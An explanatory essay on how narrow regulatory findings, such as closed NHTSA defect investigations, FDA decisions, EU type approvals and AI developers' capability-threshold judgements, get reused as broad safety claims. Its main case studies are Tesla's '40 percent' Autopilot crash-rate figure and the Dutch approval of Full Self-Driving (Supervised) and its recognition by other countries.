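# How evidence produced for narrow regulatory decisions gets reused as broad safety claims

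## What is the difference between a narrow regulatory finding and a claim that something is safe?

Safety regulators gather evidence to make decisions. A vehicle agency must decide whether a fault calls for a recall, and a medicines agency must decide whether a company may sell a new drug. Each collects roughly as much evidence as the decision needs, then publishes its conclusion, which is a regulatory finding. Companies, journalists and other authorities may later cite the finding as proof that the product is safe in general, and leave out what the agency was trying to decide. People have done this with cars, medicines and cosmetics. The same can happen with artificial intelligence (AI) models, where the company that built the model often makes the finding itself.

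To interpret a regulatory finding correctly, a reader needs to know three things: the specific question the authority gathered the evidence to answer (the decision question), how strong the evidence had to be before the authority would act (the standard of proof), and what happens when the evidence falls short (the default outcome). The default outcome is easy to overlook and may matter most. *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closes an investigation if it lacks sufficient evidence of a safety defect, and does nothing more unless new information turns up. For new drugs, however, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse approval because there is too little information to tell whether a drug is safe. An approved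 drug has therefore passed a test that it could have failed for lack of evidence, whereas a car can stay on the road after a closed investigation without passing any such test.

A finding also has a scope, which is the product version, population, conditions, outcome and comparison it applies to. The comparator, if there is one, is what the product was compared with, such as an older drug or the same car before a software update. A broad safety claim is a statement that a product is safe, or safer than something else, without the limits of the evidence behind it. Reuse beyond scope means citing a finding for a question, product, population or outcome that it did not cover.

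### Five kinds of decision

A defect investigation is a vehicle regulator's inquiry into whether a fault exists that calls for a recall. In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints but needed only 88 formal investigations, in part because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after less formal talks. To choose among possible faults, staff use a risk matrix, a grid that rates a failure by how badly it could hurt someone and how often it happens. In the generic version, a failure that could kill without warning is red at every frequency except the lowest, while one that causes only minor injuries is green at every frequency except the highest. The matrix is a sensible way to allocate a small staff's time, but it does not measure how safe a car is.

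In May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not engage. NHTSA's investigation identified no defect. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report from its Office of Defects Investigation, carmakers had not yet designed such systems to cope reliably with crossing traffic. A system can therefore work as designed, show no defect in the agency's sense, and still fail to prevent a death. NHTSA added that closing the file "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists".

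Much of the regulatory work on medicines already on sale concerns safety signals, which are patterns in reports of harm that may or may not reflect a real increase in risk. FDA posts a list of the signals it is evaluating every quarter, and it stresses on the page that carries these lists, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, that a listing does not mean the drug has the risk. A reader may wrongly take a listing as a verdict against the drug, or a closed signal as a verdict in its favour. For example, in the *April - June 2020* list, the entry for the migraine drug Aimovig ends with a decision that no action is necessary "at this time based on available information". The signal was "wrong strength", so the decision had no bearing on the drug's side effects. FDA sometimes reaches the stronger conclusion that a drug is not associated with a risk, but a reader cannot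 tell from this stock phrase whether it did so.

Drug approval comes closest to a general statement about safety, because the law uses the word. FDA must determine that a drug is safe and effective under the conditions in its labelling. But all drugs can do harm, so "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks, as FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains. FDA weighs them for the intended patients as a group. Side effects that are acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment can be unacceptable in a drug for a milder disease, as FDA tells the public on its *Development & Approval Process* page. Some things are also still unknown at approval, including how often rare serious harms occur and whether the benefit lasts.

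The amount of evidence needed for approval can also change. In June 2026, FDA issued a draft guidance that would make one good clinical trial plus confirmatory evidence the normal way to show that a drug works, instead of two trials, according to *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because FDA had already approved many drugs on a single trial. But since "safe" means that benefits outweigh risks, the strength of the evidence for a drug's benefits also affects whether it is judged safe.

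Type approval is an authority's decision, before sale, that a vehicle or component meets the applicable requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines a type of vehicle as a group that shares certain listed features, and a type may include several variants and versions. The authority certifies the type, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car it produces matches it. Checking that vehicles on the market do not endanger people is a separate activity, called market surveillance. How much type approval implies about safety therefore depends on what the requirements cover, and it probably implies least for new technology that the requirements' writers did not anticipate.

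AI developers have borrowed some of these regulatory methods. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets such thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that covers only catastrophic risks. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A higher one concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

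A model can be dangerous even if it is judged not to have crossed a risk threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of users. In the system card for *Claude Fable 5*, which reports the developer's tests, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower weapons threshold but judged that it had not crossed the higher one. It called the second judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described Fable 5 as a model the company had "made safe for general use". That claim depends on the added safeguards and does not follow from the threshold judgement.

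The table sets each decision beside the claim that readers easily mistake it for.

| Decision | Question to answer | If the evidence is thin | Broader claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a defect investigation | Is there enough evidence of a defect that poses an unreasonable risk? | The regulator closes the file | "The car has no defects" |
| Assessing a safety signal | Does this pattern of reports reflect a real risk that calls for action? | The drug usually stays on sale; the regulator may seek more data | "The drug causes this harm", or, once the signal closes, "the drug is harmless" |
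| Approving a drug for a stated use | Do the benefits outweigh the risks for these patients, used as labelled? | The regulator can refuse approval | "The drug is safe for anyone" |
| Granting type approval | Does this type meet the applicable requirements? | The authority has no basis to certify | "The authority found the car safe on the road" |
| Judging an AI model against a capability threshold | Has the model reached this level of this dangerous ability? | The developer decides under its own policy | "The model is safe" |

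### Ways of widening a finding

Suppose drivers of a small car, the 2022 Alder, complain that the brake pedal sometimes goes soft. The regulator opens an investigation into 60,000 cars, all with version 3 of the brake software. It reads 19 complaints, finds no common cause and no injuries, sees that two similar cars draw complaints at about the same rate, and closes the investigation for lack of a defect trend. The regulator has found only that reports of soft pedals in 2022 Alders with version 3, up to the closing date, did not form a pattern strong enough to pursue.

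The manufacturer then rewrites the brake software and mentions the closed investigation in its brochure for the 2024 Alder, applying the finding to a version that no investigator examined. This problem develops faster with AI than with cars. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) came out ten weeks after the *System Card* for version 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026), and the company offers each version in two forms with different safeguards, so a result about "Claude" may apply to only one form of one version. The threshold used in a finding can also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), so "below the threshold" meant something different in June than it did in April.

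Suppose a driving school buys ten Alders and tells parents that the regulator has looked into the brakes. The school is extending the finding to a wider population of drivers. Learners stamp on the pedal and ride it downhill, and hardly any of the 60,000 cars in the investigation had a learner at the wheel. A dealer in the mountains extends the finding to wider conditions of use when he cites the closed investigation to a customer who wants to tow a caravan over a pass, since most of those cars were driven in flat suburbs and weren't towing anything.

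A newspaper runs the headline "Regulator finds Alder safe", which is broader than the regulator's finding. The investigators asked about soft brake pedals, and they learned nothing about airbags, fires, or how often Alders crash.

A broad safety claim can also misuse a comparison or invent one. The regulator compared the Alder with two other cars, but only to see whether its complaint rate stood out. A salesman who says the brakes "beat the competition" is presenting roughly equal complaint rates as evidence of better braking. If he says they are better than the old Alder's, he is making a comparison that nobody made in the investigation. A comparison in NHTSA's Tesla file, which showed an almost 40 percent fall in crash rates, was reused in a similar way.

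The 2024 Alder may have excellent brakes, and the other claims may also be true, but the closed investigation gives little reason to think so. A speaker who cites it uses the regulator's authority to support something the regulator never considered. Reusing a finding can be reasonable, for instance if the new software differs from the old only in the language of its warning messages, but that requires an argument that the finding still applies, which the brochure does not give.

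### "No problem found" and "no problem exists"

A finding can also be widened by strengthening its conclusion while keeping the same product and use. For example, the manufacturer says that the cars the regulator investigated have no brake defect. This confuses absence of evidence with evidence of absence. If nobody has found signs of a fault, that is evidence of absence only if somebody looked in a way that would probably have revealed the fault. Otherwise, it is just absence of evidence.

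The evidence in a closed file depends on how investigators looked for the defect. The Alder investigators mostly read complaints. A driver whose brake pedal went soft once and then recovered may never have complained, and a driver who crashed may have blamed a wet road. If the regulator had put 200 Alders through repeated hard stops on a test track and found no loss of brake pressure, it would have had some evidence that the defect was absent, at least under those conditions, though it would need statistics to determine how much.

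In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA ran a Model S and a comparable Mercedes through three kinds of rear-end scenario. The cars avoided a crash in most of the runs, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA's statement that it had not identified a defect trend "at this time" is much weaker than these direct test results, and the agency reserved the right to return to the matter.

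Regulators have reason to distinguish between finding no defect and concluding that a product is safe. Starting in 2007, NHTSA's defect office reviewed reports that airbags in some General Motors cars had failed to open, and it decided not to investigate. The office never identified the cause, a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. More than 110 deaths were later linked to the switch. Until the cause was found, anyone could have truthfully said that the regulator had looked at these cars and found no defect.

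### Two other faults

Reusing a finding beyond its scope is easy to confuse with a flawed analysis or a false statement. The analysis would be flawed if an analyst at the regulator had divided the Alder complaints by 60,000 cars when only 20,000 had reached customers. The complaint rate would be a third of its true value, which would invalidate the comparison with the two similar cars and undermine the narrow finding itself. If the analysis was sound but the manufacturer advertised that the regulator had tested and certified the brakes, the advertisement would be false, because the regulator did neither.

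A finding can be reused beyond its scope without either kind of error. For example, the regulator's closing sentence could appear word for word in the brochure for the 2024 Alder, with the correct date, under a photograph of the new car.

A single case may contain all three faults. The regulator miscounts complaints, the manufacturer describes the result as a certificate, and a newspaper applies it to next year's model. The faults should be distinguished because each needs a different correction. A recount fixes the complaint rate and a retraction corrects the manufacturer's description, but neither would help a buyer who relied on the newspaper. Similarly, the manufacturer could show that the regulator's arithmetic was right and still have no evidence about the 2024 brakes.

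## How did a recall investigation become proof that Autopilot cuts crashes by 40 percent?

In its investigation of the 2016 Florida crash (PE16-007), NHTSA miscalculated how often Teslas crashed before and after they received part of the Autopilot system. Tesla and much of the press then cited the result as a measurement of Autopilot, which would have been wrong even if the calculation had been correct.

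### The investigation and its crash rates

In 2016, Autopilot's two main parts were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and slowed the car for traffic ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. NHTSA worked out that the truck in Florida should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour.

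On 28 June 2016 NHTSA opened an investigation into the design and performance of "any automated driving systems in use" when the car crashed. The investigation covered 43,781 Teslas from model years 2014 to 2016, and NHTSA suspected that their Autopilot or automatic emergency braking might not work as designed. Staff examined the braking system, how drivers interact with Autopilot, data from other crashes, and Tesla's software updates. They did not examine whether the name "Autopilot" was a problem, although authorities elsewhere had raised concerns about it.

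The crash rates take up one paragraph and one chart in NHTSA's closing report of 19 January 2017. Investigators used records supplied by Tesla to calculate how many crashes with airbag deployment occurred per million miles driven before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8. NHTSA wrote that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

NHTSA qualified this in two footnotes. In one, it noted that only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before installation. In the other, it explained that the rates covered all miles and were "not limited to actual Autopilot use", so a car whose owner never switched Autosteer on would still count towards the lower rate.

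NHTSA then closed the investigation, stating that this did not mean it had found the cars free of defects. The disclaimer is close to boilerplate. NHTSA used nearly the same words when it closed a different Tesla inquiry in April 2026, according to the electric-car news site Electrek.

### The first headlines

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the 40 percent sentence word for word on the day the report came out, without its footnotes. Korosec (2017), in *Tesla’s Autopilot Tech Has Made Its Cars 40% Safer*, reproduced the tweet and mentioned that the rates counted crashes in which airbags deployed, before and after installation. But the headline, in the business magazine Fortune, turned a rate of one kind of crash into a claim about the overall safety of the cars.

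A Bloomberg article, which ran the next day in Claims Journal as *Tesla’s Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes* (2017), went further and told readers that installing Autopilot "prevents crashes". It also described the data as a perfect before-and-after comparison, because owners could buy the software after they bought the car. The writer apparently misread the first footnote, reporting that a third of the *mileage* came before the upgrade, when NHTSA had written that a third of the *cars* had any earlier mileage. By the agency's totals, released much later, the share of the mileage was closer to a fifth.

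Including the caveat did not always help. The technology site BGR told readers that Autosteer was available in these cars but not necessarily on when they crashed. It then concluded that just having it available had reduced crash rates by about 40 percent, which it called "a truly staggering improvement". The writer should have been suspicious of such a large effect from a feature that may have been off.

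NHTSA's spokesman, Bryan Thomas, warned that week about the limits of automatic braking and the need for drivers' full attention, in remarks quoted by Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade publication. The same article presented the crash rates as a sign that Autopilot had made Teslas safer overall, and reported no caution from him on that point.

### Tesla's statement after the Mountain View crash

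On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. A week later Tesla confirmed that Autopilot had been on. In the same statement, which Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation* printed in full, the company wrote that the US government had found that the "first iteration" of Autopilot cut crash rates by up to 40 percent.

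Musk's tweet had at least kept NHTSA's wording. The new sentence described a drop that followed the installation of Autosteer as a reduction caused by Autopilot, and presented this as a government finding. It also no longer mentioned that the 2017 figure came from Tesla's own records.

The words "first iteration" limited the claim, but they also made it less relevant to this crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident summary, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, lists the car as a 2017 model, newer than any car in NHTSA's file. Tesla addressed this difference by saying internal data confirmed that recent updates had made the system more reliable, but it did not include the data in the statement. A few paragraphs later, Tesla wrote that Autopilot "unequivocally makes the world safer".

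Morris (2018), writing in Fortune the next day, repeated the finding without attributing it to Tesla. He wrote that the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, had found that Autopilot reduces crash rates by 40 percent. Readers would have had no reason to think the figure came from a single paragraph in a defect investigation.

### What NHTSA had been checking

In May 2018, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, NHTSA said it had made a "cursory comparison" to see whether cars with Autosteer had higher crash rates, which might have meant that more investigation was needed. The agency said it had not checked whether drivers had Autosteer switched on and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". Tesla declined to comment.

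The investigators only needed to know whether crashes had clearly risen, which would have given them a reason to keep investigating. When they saw a fall instead, they could move on without finding out what had caused it or whether it was exactly 40 percent.

Tesla and the journalists could not have learned this purpose from the 2017 report, though. NHTSA stated the drop there as a plain result, without explaining why it had made the comparison or how many crashes were involved. The agency waited almost 16 months to call the work cursory, and by then Tesla had cited the figure after another death. NHTSA is therefore partly responsible for how others used the figure. BGR reversed its position within a day of the clarification, in *The Statistic Tesla Has Been Using For Autopilot Safety Is Virtually Meaningless*.

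### Redoing the arithmetic

NHTSA had published the two rates but not the counts behind them. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland data analysis company that had criticised the agency before, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017. NHTSA missed its own deadline for answering, and the company sued in June. The agency did not tell the company until July that it had refused the request, saying that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". A court ruled against NHTSA's position, and the government released the data in November 2018. The company published its analysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

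The totals do reproduce NHTSA's figure:

- Before installation: 86 airbag deployments ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles
- After installation: 192 airbag deployments ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

That is a fall of 39 percent, but there is a problem with the mileage data. To split a car's mileage into before and after, an analyst needs the odometer reading at the moment Tesla installed Autosteer. NHTSA had asked Tesla for this, but instead received the last reading before installation and the next reading after it. For some cars these were identical, which gives the exact mileage at installation. For others they were far apart, or one or both were missing. Quality Control Systems Corp. sorted nearly all the cars into four groups according to what was known.

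| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbags and miles counted before | Airbags and miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Both, but with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

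The zero mileages are the easiest problem to see. For the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, NHTSA counted 15 airbag deployments before installation but no miles. It treated the cars with neither reading as if Tesla had sold them with Autosteer already installed, yet three of those had a deployment before installation. NHTSA therefore counted 18 of the 86 early deployments without counting any miles for those cars, which made the rate before installation too high.

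Some cars had a gap between their last mileage reading before Tesla installed Autosteer and their first reading after, and NHTSA left out the miles driven in that gap. If the two readings were 3,000 and 9,000 miles, NHTSA counted 3,000 miles as before installation, started counting the miles after from 9,000, and dropped the 6,000 in between. Leaving out miles inflates both crash rates, but it inflates the earlier one more if fewer miles were driven in that period. In the 8,881 cars with gaps, the dropped miles came to about 59 million, which is 2.6 times the miles NHTSA counted for those cars before installation and slightly less than the miles it counted after.

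A rough calculation shows that the 59 million missing miles could turn a fall in the crash rate into a rise. For the cars in the first two rows, for which NHTSA counted some miles in both periods, the combined rate fell from 1.05 to 0.94, or by 11 percent. If half of the missing miles came before installation, adding them back makes the rates 0.72 before and 0.75 after, a slight rise. The change could be anything from a fall of about 40 percent, if all the missing miles came after installation, to a rise of about 70 percent, if they all came before. The released data do not give the true split, so we cannot tell from them which happened. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the missing miles were concentrated in cars with very little counted mileage before installation, which suggests that NHTSA had missed a lot of early driving.

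The first footnote was wrong for the same reason. About 28,900 cars, roughly two thirds of the total rather than one third, had been driven before they got Autosteer. NHTSA had counted those earlier miles for only half of these cars.

### The cars with complete records

The 5,714 cars with an exact reading have no missing miles, and their rate rose rather than fell after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag deployments per million miles, an increase of 59 percent. Quality Control Systems Corp. also used logistic regression to estimate the odds of a deployment, adjusting for distance driven. The odds were 2.4 times as high after installation, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.57 to 3.8.

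These rates do not show that Autosteer causes crashes. The cars are 13 percent of the total and are in the group because of how their data happened to be recorded, so they may not resemble the rest. The rates also cover all miles, whether or not Autosteer was on.

NHTSA's data also had a survivorship bias, because every car in it eventually received Autopilot. A Tesla wrecked before the software came out never entered the data, while one wrecked afterwards stayed in. This would make the earlier period look safer than it was. Of the 86 cars whose airbags deployed in that period, 83 were later back on the road, as one might expect if the worst crashes were missing.

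In the regression, cars that drove further were less likely to have an airbag deploy, although more driving should mean more chances to crash. Quality Control Systems Corp. suggested that the data might be inaccurate, or that cars under repair after a crash were driving fewer miles. This odd result probably also exaggerates the odds ratio. The same cars had 64 deployments after installation and 32 before, so the unadjusted ratio is about 2. They drove more miles after installation, so adjusting for distance should have lowered the ratio, but it raised it. The 59 percent rise is the better summary, though it too is based on fewer than a hundred crashes. The company wrote that it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

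Insurance claims provide some separate evidence. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which US insurers fund, compared claims for the Tesla Model S before and after Tesla switched on Autopilot in October 2015. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) reports that claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 13 percent, while claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property did not change. The analysts could not tell which owners had bought Autopilot or whether it was on during a crash, so the comparison does not measure the effect of using Autopilot either.

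The insurance analysts did avoid one problem in NHTSA's comparison. Tesla had switched on forward collision warning in January 2015, and automatic emergency braking and blind spot warning in March. Some of NHTSA's early miles came from before those features were active, so the features could have caused part of any real fall in crashes. The analysts started their earlier period only once collision warning was on. Their modest result is still compatible with some benefit from Autopilot or its related features, but it is far below 40 percent.

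### Why a correct rate would not have been enough

The crash rate mixed miles driven on Autopilot with miles driven by hand. Even if Tesla had recorded the exact mileage for every car, and the rate really had fallen by 40 percent, the claim that Autopilot caused the fall would have had little support.

In *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2018) calculated what the claim would require. If drivers had Autopilot on for half their miles, and it had no effect on the other half, a 40 percent fall in crashes overall would mean an 80 percent fall while it was on. About a fifth of the vehicles in reported crashes in Pennsylvania had been hit from behind, which Autopilot could rarely prevent, so it would have had to prevent nearly every other kind of crash. Smith thought other explanations were worth considering, including the braking and warning features Tesla had added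 in the meantime.

Measuring Autopilot's effect on crashes requires comparing crash rates with the system on and off, on similar roads and with similar drivers. In late 2018, Tesla began publishing separate rates for driving with and without Autopilot. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million miles without it, according to Claims Journal. These figures reflect whether Autopilot was in use, not just whether it was installed. But Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways, where crashes per mile are generally less frequent, so the comparison is partly between types of road.

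The first error was also harder to detect than the second. It took a lawsuit and two years to find the missing miles, so a journalist in 2017 could not have been expected to know about them. But any journalist who read the second footnote on the day of publication could have seen that the rates did not measure Autopilot in use.

The miscalculation also mattered for NHTSA's own purpose. Its staff were checking whether crashes increased after Autosteer was installed, and overstating the earlier crash rate would tend to hide an increase. NHTSA had other grounds for closing the investigation, and a correct analysis might only have been inconclusive, but it would have been less reassuring. Smith was forgiving when the reanalysis came out, telling Claims Journal that an overworked agency had done a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which then probably took on more significance than anyone had intended.

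Tesla replied less carefully to the reanalysis, saying that the data covered only about half a percent of the miles its cars had by then driven. That was a fair reason for caution about the new result, but it applied equally to the 40 percent figure Tesla had been citing. The company also pointed out that NHTSA had found no defects in Autopilot's design or performance, again using the closed investigation as evidence in Autopilot's favour.

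### The later investigation and the recall

NHTSA had reserved the right to return to the matter, and crashes involving first responders led it to open a new inquiry. In June 2022 it upgraded that inquiry to a more advanced investigation, EA22002, which eventually covered about two million Teslas, including the older models from the first investigation. The question was now whether Autopilot's controls did enough to keep drivers attentive.

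NHTSA had also changed its method. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the agency did not rely on a "simplistic crash rate comparison" between Tesla and other carmakers. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device deploys, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Tesla also doesn't learn of some severe crashes, for example when the impact damages the car's antenna. NHTSA had based the 40 percent figure on airbag deployments.

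Investigators instead reviewed 956 crashes, using video and vehicle logs where they had them. They set aside about half because the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, there was too little data or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the remaining 467, the largest group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these were fatal. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. One of the fatal crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled the one in Florida. A Tesla at highway speed ran into the side of a truck turning across its path.

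In 2017 NHTSA wrote that Tesla's safeguards appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risk from driver misuse. In 2024 it concluded that weak driver monitoring, combined with a permissive system, had left a "critical safety gap" and led to avoidable crashes. By then Tesla's software had changed and the agency had far more crashes to study, so the later conclusion does not prove that the earlier one was unreasonable at the time.

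The later investigation does not show that Teslas crash more often with Autopilot than without it, and citing it as proof would repeat the 2017 mistake in the opposite direction. NHTSA selected crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and did not calculate how often such crashes happen per mile.

Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, on 12 December 2023. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and committed to a remedy that included more effective warnings. By January 2026 it had applied the remedy to all but about 24,000 of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the new warnings keep drivers attentive. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into that question in April 2024, on the same day it closed EA22002.

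## How does one country's vehicle approval become safety evidence in others?

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use. In the European Union, vehicles need type approval, and the law is designed so that once one national authority grants it, other member states can rely on its findings. Since April 2026, eleven countries have followed a single Dutch approval of Tesla's newer driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

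The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April after more than a year and a half of tests. The system handles many driving tasks, including steering. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over at once. RDW told the public that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

### What RDW had to decide

According to Electrek, the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which sets international rules for systems that assist a driver who stays in control. RDW had to decide whether FSD met those rules and, where it broke existing rules, whether it qualified for an exemption. To exempt new technology, the EU mainly requires the applicant to show that it offers at least the same level of safety and environmental protection as the current requirements, according to a background note from the Finnish transport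 agency, Traficom (2026).

FSD departs from those requirements in several ways. Authorities could already approve hands-off driving on motorways, but FSD allows it on other roads too. It can also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. FSD needed further exemptions because the rules were written for separate functions working side by side, and it is a single system.

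RDW therefore compared FSD with a set of legal requirements. It did not have to find out whether people using FSD crash less often than other drivers, or whether FSD is safer than the assistance systems that BMW and Ford sell.

### RDW's evidence

The fullest account of the evidence is RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after the Dutch parliament discussed the approval on 16 June. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD.

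Most of those kilometres must have come from Tesla's test vehicles, because covering them all in 3,000 hours would have required averaging 600 kilometres an hour. RDW says it checked that Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. It compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that did not have FSD.

It is unclear what outcome RDW compared. It can hardly have been serious crashes, because the European data set covers only 1.8 million kilometres, or about 1.1 million miles. Airbags deployed roughly once per million miles in the older American Teslas that NHTSA studied in 2017. At that rate, RDW would have expected about one deployment, far too few to tell a safer system from a more dangerous one. More frequent events, such as hard braking, could have produced a usable comparison, but RDW has not published any results.

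RDW may still have been right to approve FSD. Regulators can use track tests to show that a system brakes for a pedestrian or detects a distracted driver without waiting for crashes to accumulate. The tests are weaker evidence about how often ordinary owners will crash over several years.

### From "safer than" to "at least as safe as"

In April, RDW told the public that FSD "is safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In the explanation it published after the parliamentary debate, RDW wrote that FSD "is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". It gave driver monitoring as the reason both times and did not explain the change.

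In the first sentence, RDW claims that FSD is better than its rivals. The second, later wording would be true even if they were equally safe, which is closer to what the law required RDW to establish. But it still compares FSD with other assistance systems in general, whereas the data comparison RDW describes was with other Teslas. Some of those may have been using Tesla's older Autopilot, but none had BMW's or Ford's system. RDW itself made a broader claim than its decision needed, in the announcement that journalists and foreign officials were most likely to read.

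RDW also said in both texts that assistance systems contribute to road safety when drivers use them correctly. NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation showed that correct use is a lot to assume.

European Teslas run different software from American ones, and RDW warned from the start, in its April announcement, that the US version of FSD is "NOT comparable" to the European one. American crash statistics therefore could not simply be added to the Dutch finding.

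### How other countries can use the approval

The Dutch approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other member states can choose to recognise it on their own territory. RDW has also asked the European Commission to extend it to the whole EU, which requires a vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where every member state has a representative.

Estonia and Belgium were among the first to recognise the approval (Reuters, *Finland may approve Tesla's supervised self-driving software before EU vote*, June 2026). Denmark, the Czech Republic and Croatia also recognised it that year, and Latvia became the tenth approving country in October. Finland followed on 10 November and Italy about a week later. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, put the total at 12 of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands.

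A country can recognise another's approval without using the evidence beyond its original scope. The Danish authority faces much the same question as RDW, about the same European software. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and parts, and if every country had to repeat the tests behind each one, the work would take up nearly all of the authorities' time.

FSD calls for more caution for two reasons. First, roads, weather and driving habits differ between countries, which matters more for a system that drives than for a headlamp. Second, an exemption takes more judgement than an ordinary approval. Two authorities that measure a headlamp against a written standard should get the same result, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a new technology is as safe as rules written for an older one require. The potential for disagreement is a good reason to give all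 the member states a vote.

### What Finland checked

Traficom said in June that it was reviewing the approval documents with RDW and Tesla before deciding whether to recognise the approval, so it had access to more information than the public did. It wanted to be sure that drivers could control the car as well as they can with systems already on the market.

Traficom considered how a driver would take back control, including on slippery roads and at higher speeds. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first move them there, possibly while the system is turning it, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Traficom also looked at overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, which are typical of Finnish highways, because Tesla's manual warns that FSD does not work optimally on sharply curving roads. It also asked whether the approval accounted for wear,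 since Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular condition inspections.

Another problem was that drivers could let FSD exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent, which would allow 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Tesla argued that drivers needed this flexibility when the system misread the limit or other traffic was going faster. Traficom accepted that the feature had a purpose but pointed out that it also allowed deliberate speeding, and that speeding is very common in Finland.

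Traficom's approach is a good example of how to reuse a finding. It looked for ways in which Finnish conditions might make the Dutch test results less relevant, rather than repeating the tests. Some of its own evidence was less precise. It wrote that FSD had coped with difficult weather in "tests and experiences from other markets", but did not name them. If they included the United States, RDW's warning about the software would apply.

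By the time Finland recognised the approval, Tesla had changed the system's name and its speed controls. According to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026), Traficom still warned that snow, slush and road grime could interfere with FSD, and said that recognition would let customers get to know the system before the hardest winter conditions. BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland* reported that Traficom also said its decision did not commit Finland to voting yes in the EU committee.

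### Reliance on the Dutch work

Other authorities may have been less thorough. In October, a Reuters investigation in Claims Journal, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), found that regulators elsewhere were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote. The procedure is partly designed to allow this, but it makes the number of approvals weaker evidence of safety. If most of twelve approvals rest on one set of tests, any mistake in those tests affects every approval that relies on them, and the twelfth approval adds little evidence to the first.

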